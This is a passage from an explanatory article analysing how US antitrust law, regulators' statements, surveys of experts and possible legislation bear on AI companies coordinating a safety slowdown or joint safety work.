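| Agreeing to release finished models later | No | The Act excludes restrictions on marketing |
| Asking Congress for an exemption together | Not needed | Antitrust law already allows joint lobbying |
| One lab deciding alone to pause | Not needed | Section 1 applies only to agreements |

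A notice would therefore have protected the safety work but left the companies open to treble damages for the alleged slowdown.

Even the safety work might have lacked protection, because the notice had to take effect before the subscribers sued. A notice filed on August 17 would have taken effect by September 16, two days before the lawsuit, but one filed on September 1 would have taken effect too late if the government had used the full 30 days to publish it.

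### "Alarm bells" and "moat-digging"

Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, gave the first public sign of the administration's view on September 15. When companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, he said, "all of my alarm bells go off." He said the companies wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" and "everyone should be deeply suspicious". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

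President Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". He asked why the companies would want rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". On September 19 he said he was forming an AI task force and would appoint an "AI czar". Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had recently told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption to collaborate.

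Law360 reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and that in October the administration called the request "moat-digging". In business, a moat is anything that protects an established company from competitors. The exemption goes well beyond the waiver for conversations that Amodei's essay described.

Ferguson's warning makes most sense for the combination he described. Expensive safety rules can be easier for a large lab to meet than for a start-up. A slowdown by itself would help the start-up. If two leading labs are six months ahead of a start-up and both stop for three months, the start-up would be only three months behind. The leaders would benefit if new rules also held back the start-up.

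Hawley's worry about collusion applies even without new rules. Labs that agree to slow down can all spend less on training without losing customers to one another, so they could profit from a slowdown even if it let outsiders catch up.

Trump and Ferguson may both simply have distrusted the companies, but their objections don't fit well together. Regulation that bankrupted the leading labs would not protect their position.

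The administration also wants American labs to stay ahead of China, which a slowdown could make harder. The argument from foreign competition had helped chipmakers get antitrust relief in 1984, but it became a reason to refuse AI companies the most ambitious relief they wanted.

In their Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) also reject the exemption, which the article's summary calls "a ruse". But they propose a way to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead.

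The companies can point out that Amodei announced the plan and its legal problem openly, which would be unusual for someone starting a cartel, and that even the plaintiffs suing his company don't claim that he invented the danger. But sincere companies can still use safety to protect themselves from competition. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Steel conduit makers, for example, recruited people to join a private fire-safety association and vote to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that they could not defend this as lobbying, even though many governments adopted the code as law.

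Nobody can tell from public statements how far commercial motives shaped the request, because a lab that feared a disaster might propose the same pause as one that wanted to spend less on training. The charge of pretext is more convincing against the broad exemption than against a narrow waiver, because companies can't easily profit from permission to discuss a dangerous model unless they also agree on what to sell.

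### Existing law, guidance or a new statute

Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests, and that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. An expert in the Chamber survey likewise thought a standard-setting organization might be able to handle safety under current law.

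*Buist* is weak evidence against this view, even though the companies were sued within a week of the essay. The plaintiffs are attacking an alleged slowdown, not joint testing, and anyone can file a weak case. A better objection is that fear of a long lawsuit can stop cooperation that a court would eventually allow. The expert who suggested a standards body accepted that risk, seeing little reason to "clutter the law with bespoke exceptions". That is reasonable for routine testing, where little would probably be lost, but harder to defend if the lost cooperation might have prevented a catastrophe.

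The Chamber's survey, published on November 17, asked whether antitrust law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. The most common answer was guidance without an exemption. One expert stressed that the Justice Department would have to answer requests for business review letters promptly, and another wished for more confidence in today's agencies.

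Guidance would not bind private plaintiffs like the four subscribers, but it could show labs how to keep safety research separate from decisions about pace, which would leave such plaintiffs with less evidence. Ferguson might accept such guidance, since in 2024 he opposed withdrawing the old guidelines on cooperation between competitors. But guidance can do little for an agreed slowdown. One of its supporters in the survey doubted that agencies should weigh safety against competition at all, because the engineers' case arguably forbids it and the agencies lack the expertise.

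Felstead would prefer to achieve a slowdown through a law that requires developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds. Labs would need no antitrust exemption to obey the law, and they would not choose its terms.

Some critics of the companies want legislation too. In October, after AI leaders signed a "constitution" to police themselves, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called on Congress to help regulate AI. She called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). One of the experts who told the Chamber that no exemption was necessary also favored regulating AI before it causes harm, arguing that major developers had shown they lack the right incentives.

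Congress could write such a law badly, and several of the Chamber's experts had little faith in it. But they mainly objected to an antitrust exemption, which would let companies decide when to restrain competition. A requirement to stop would leave that decision to lawmakers or a regulator, who would still need reliable tests and the expertise to set the thresholds.

The politics are a bigger obstacle. Felstead saw no sign in June that such a law was coming, and by September the president had rejected regulation. An American law also could not make labs in China stop, so it would not by itself meet Anthropic's condition that developers in several countries pause together. A private agreement among the four companies in *Buist* would fall short for the same reason.
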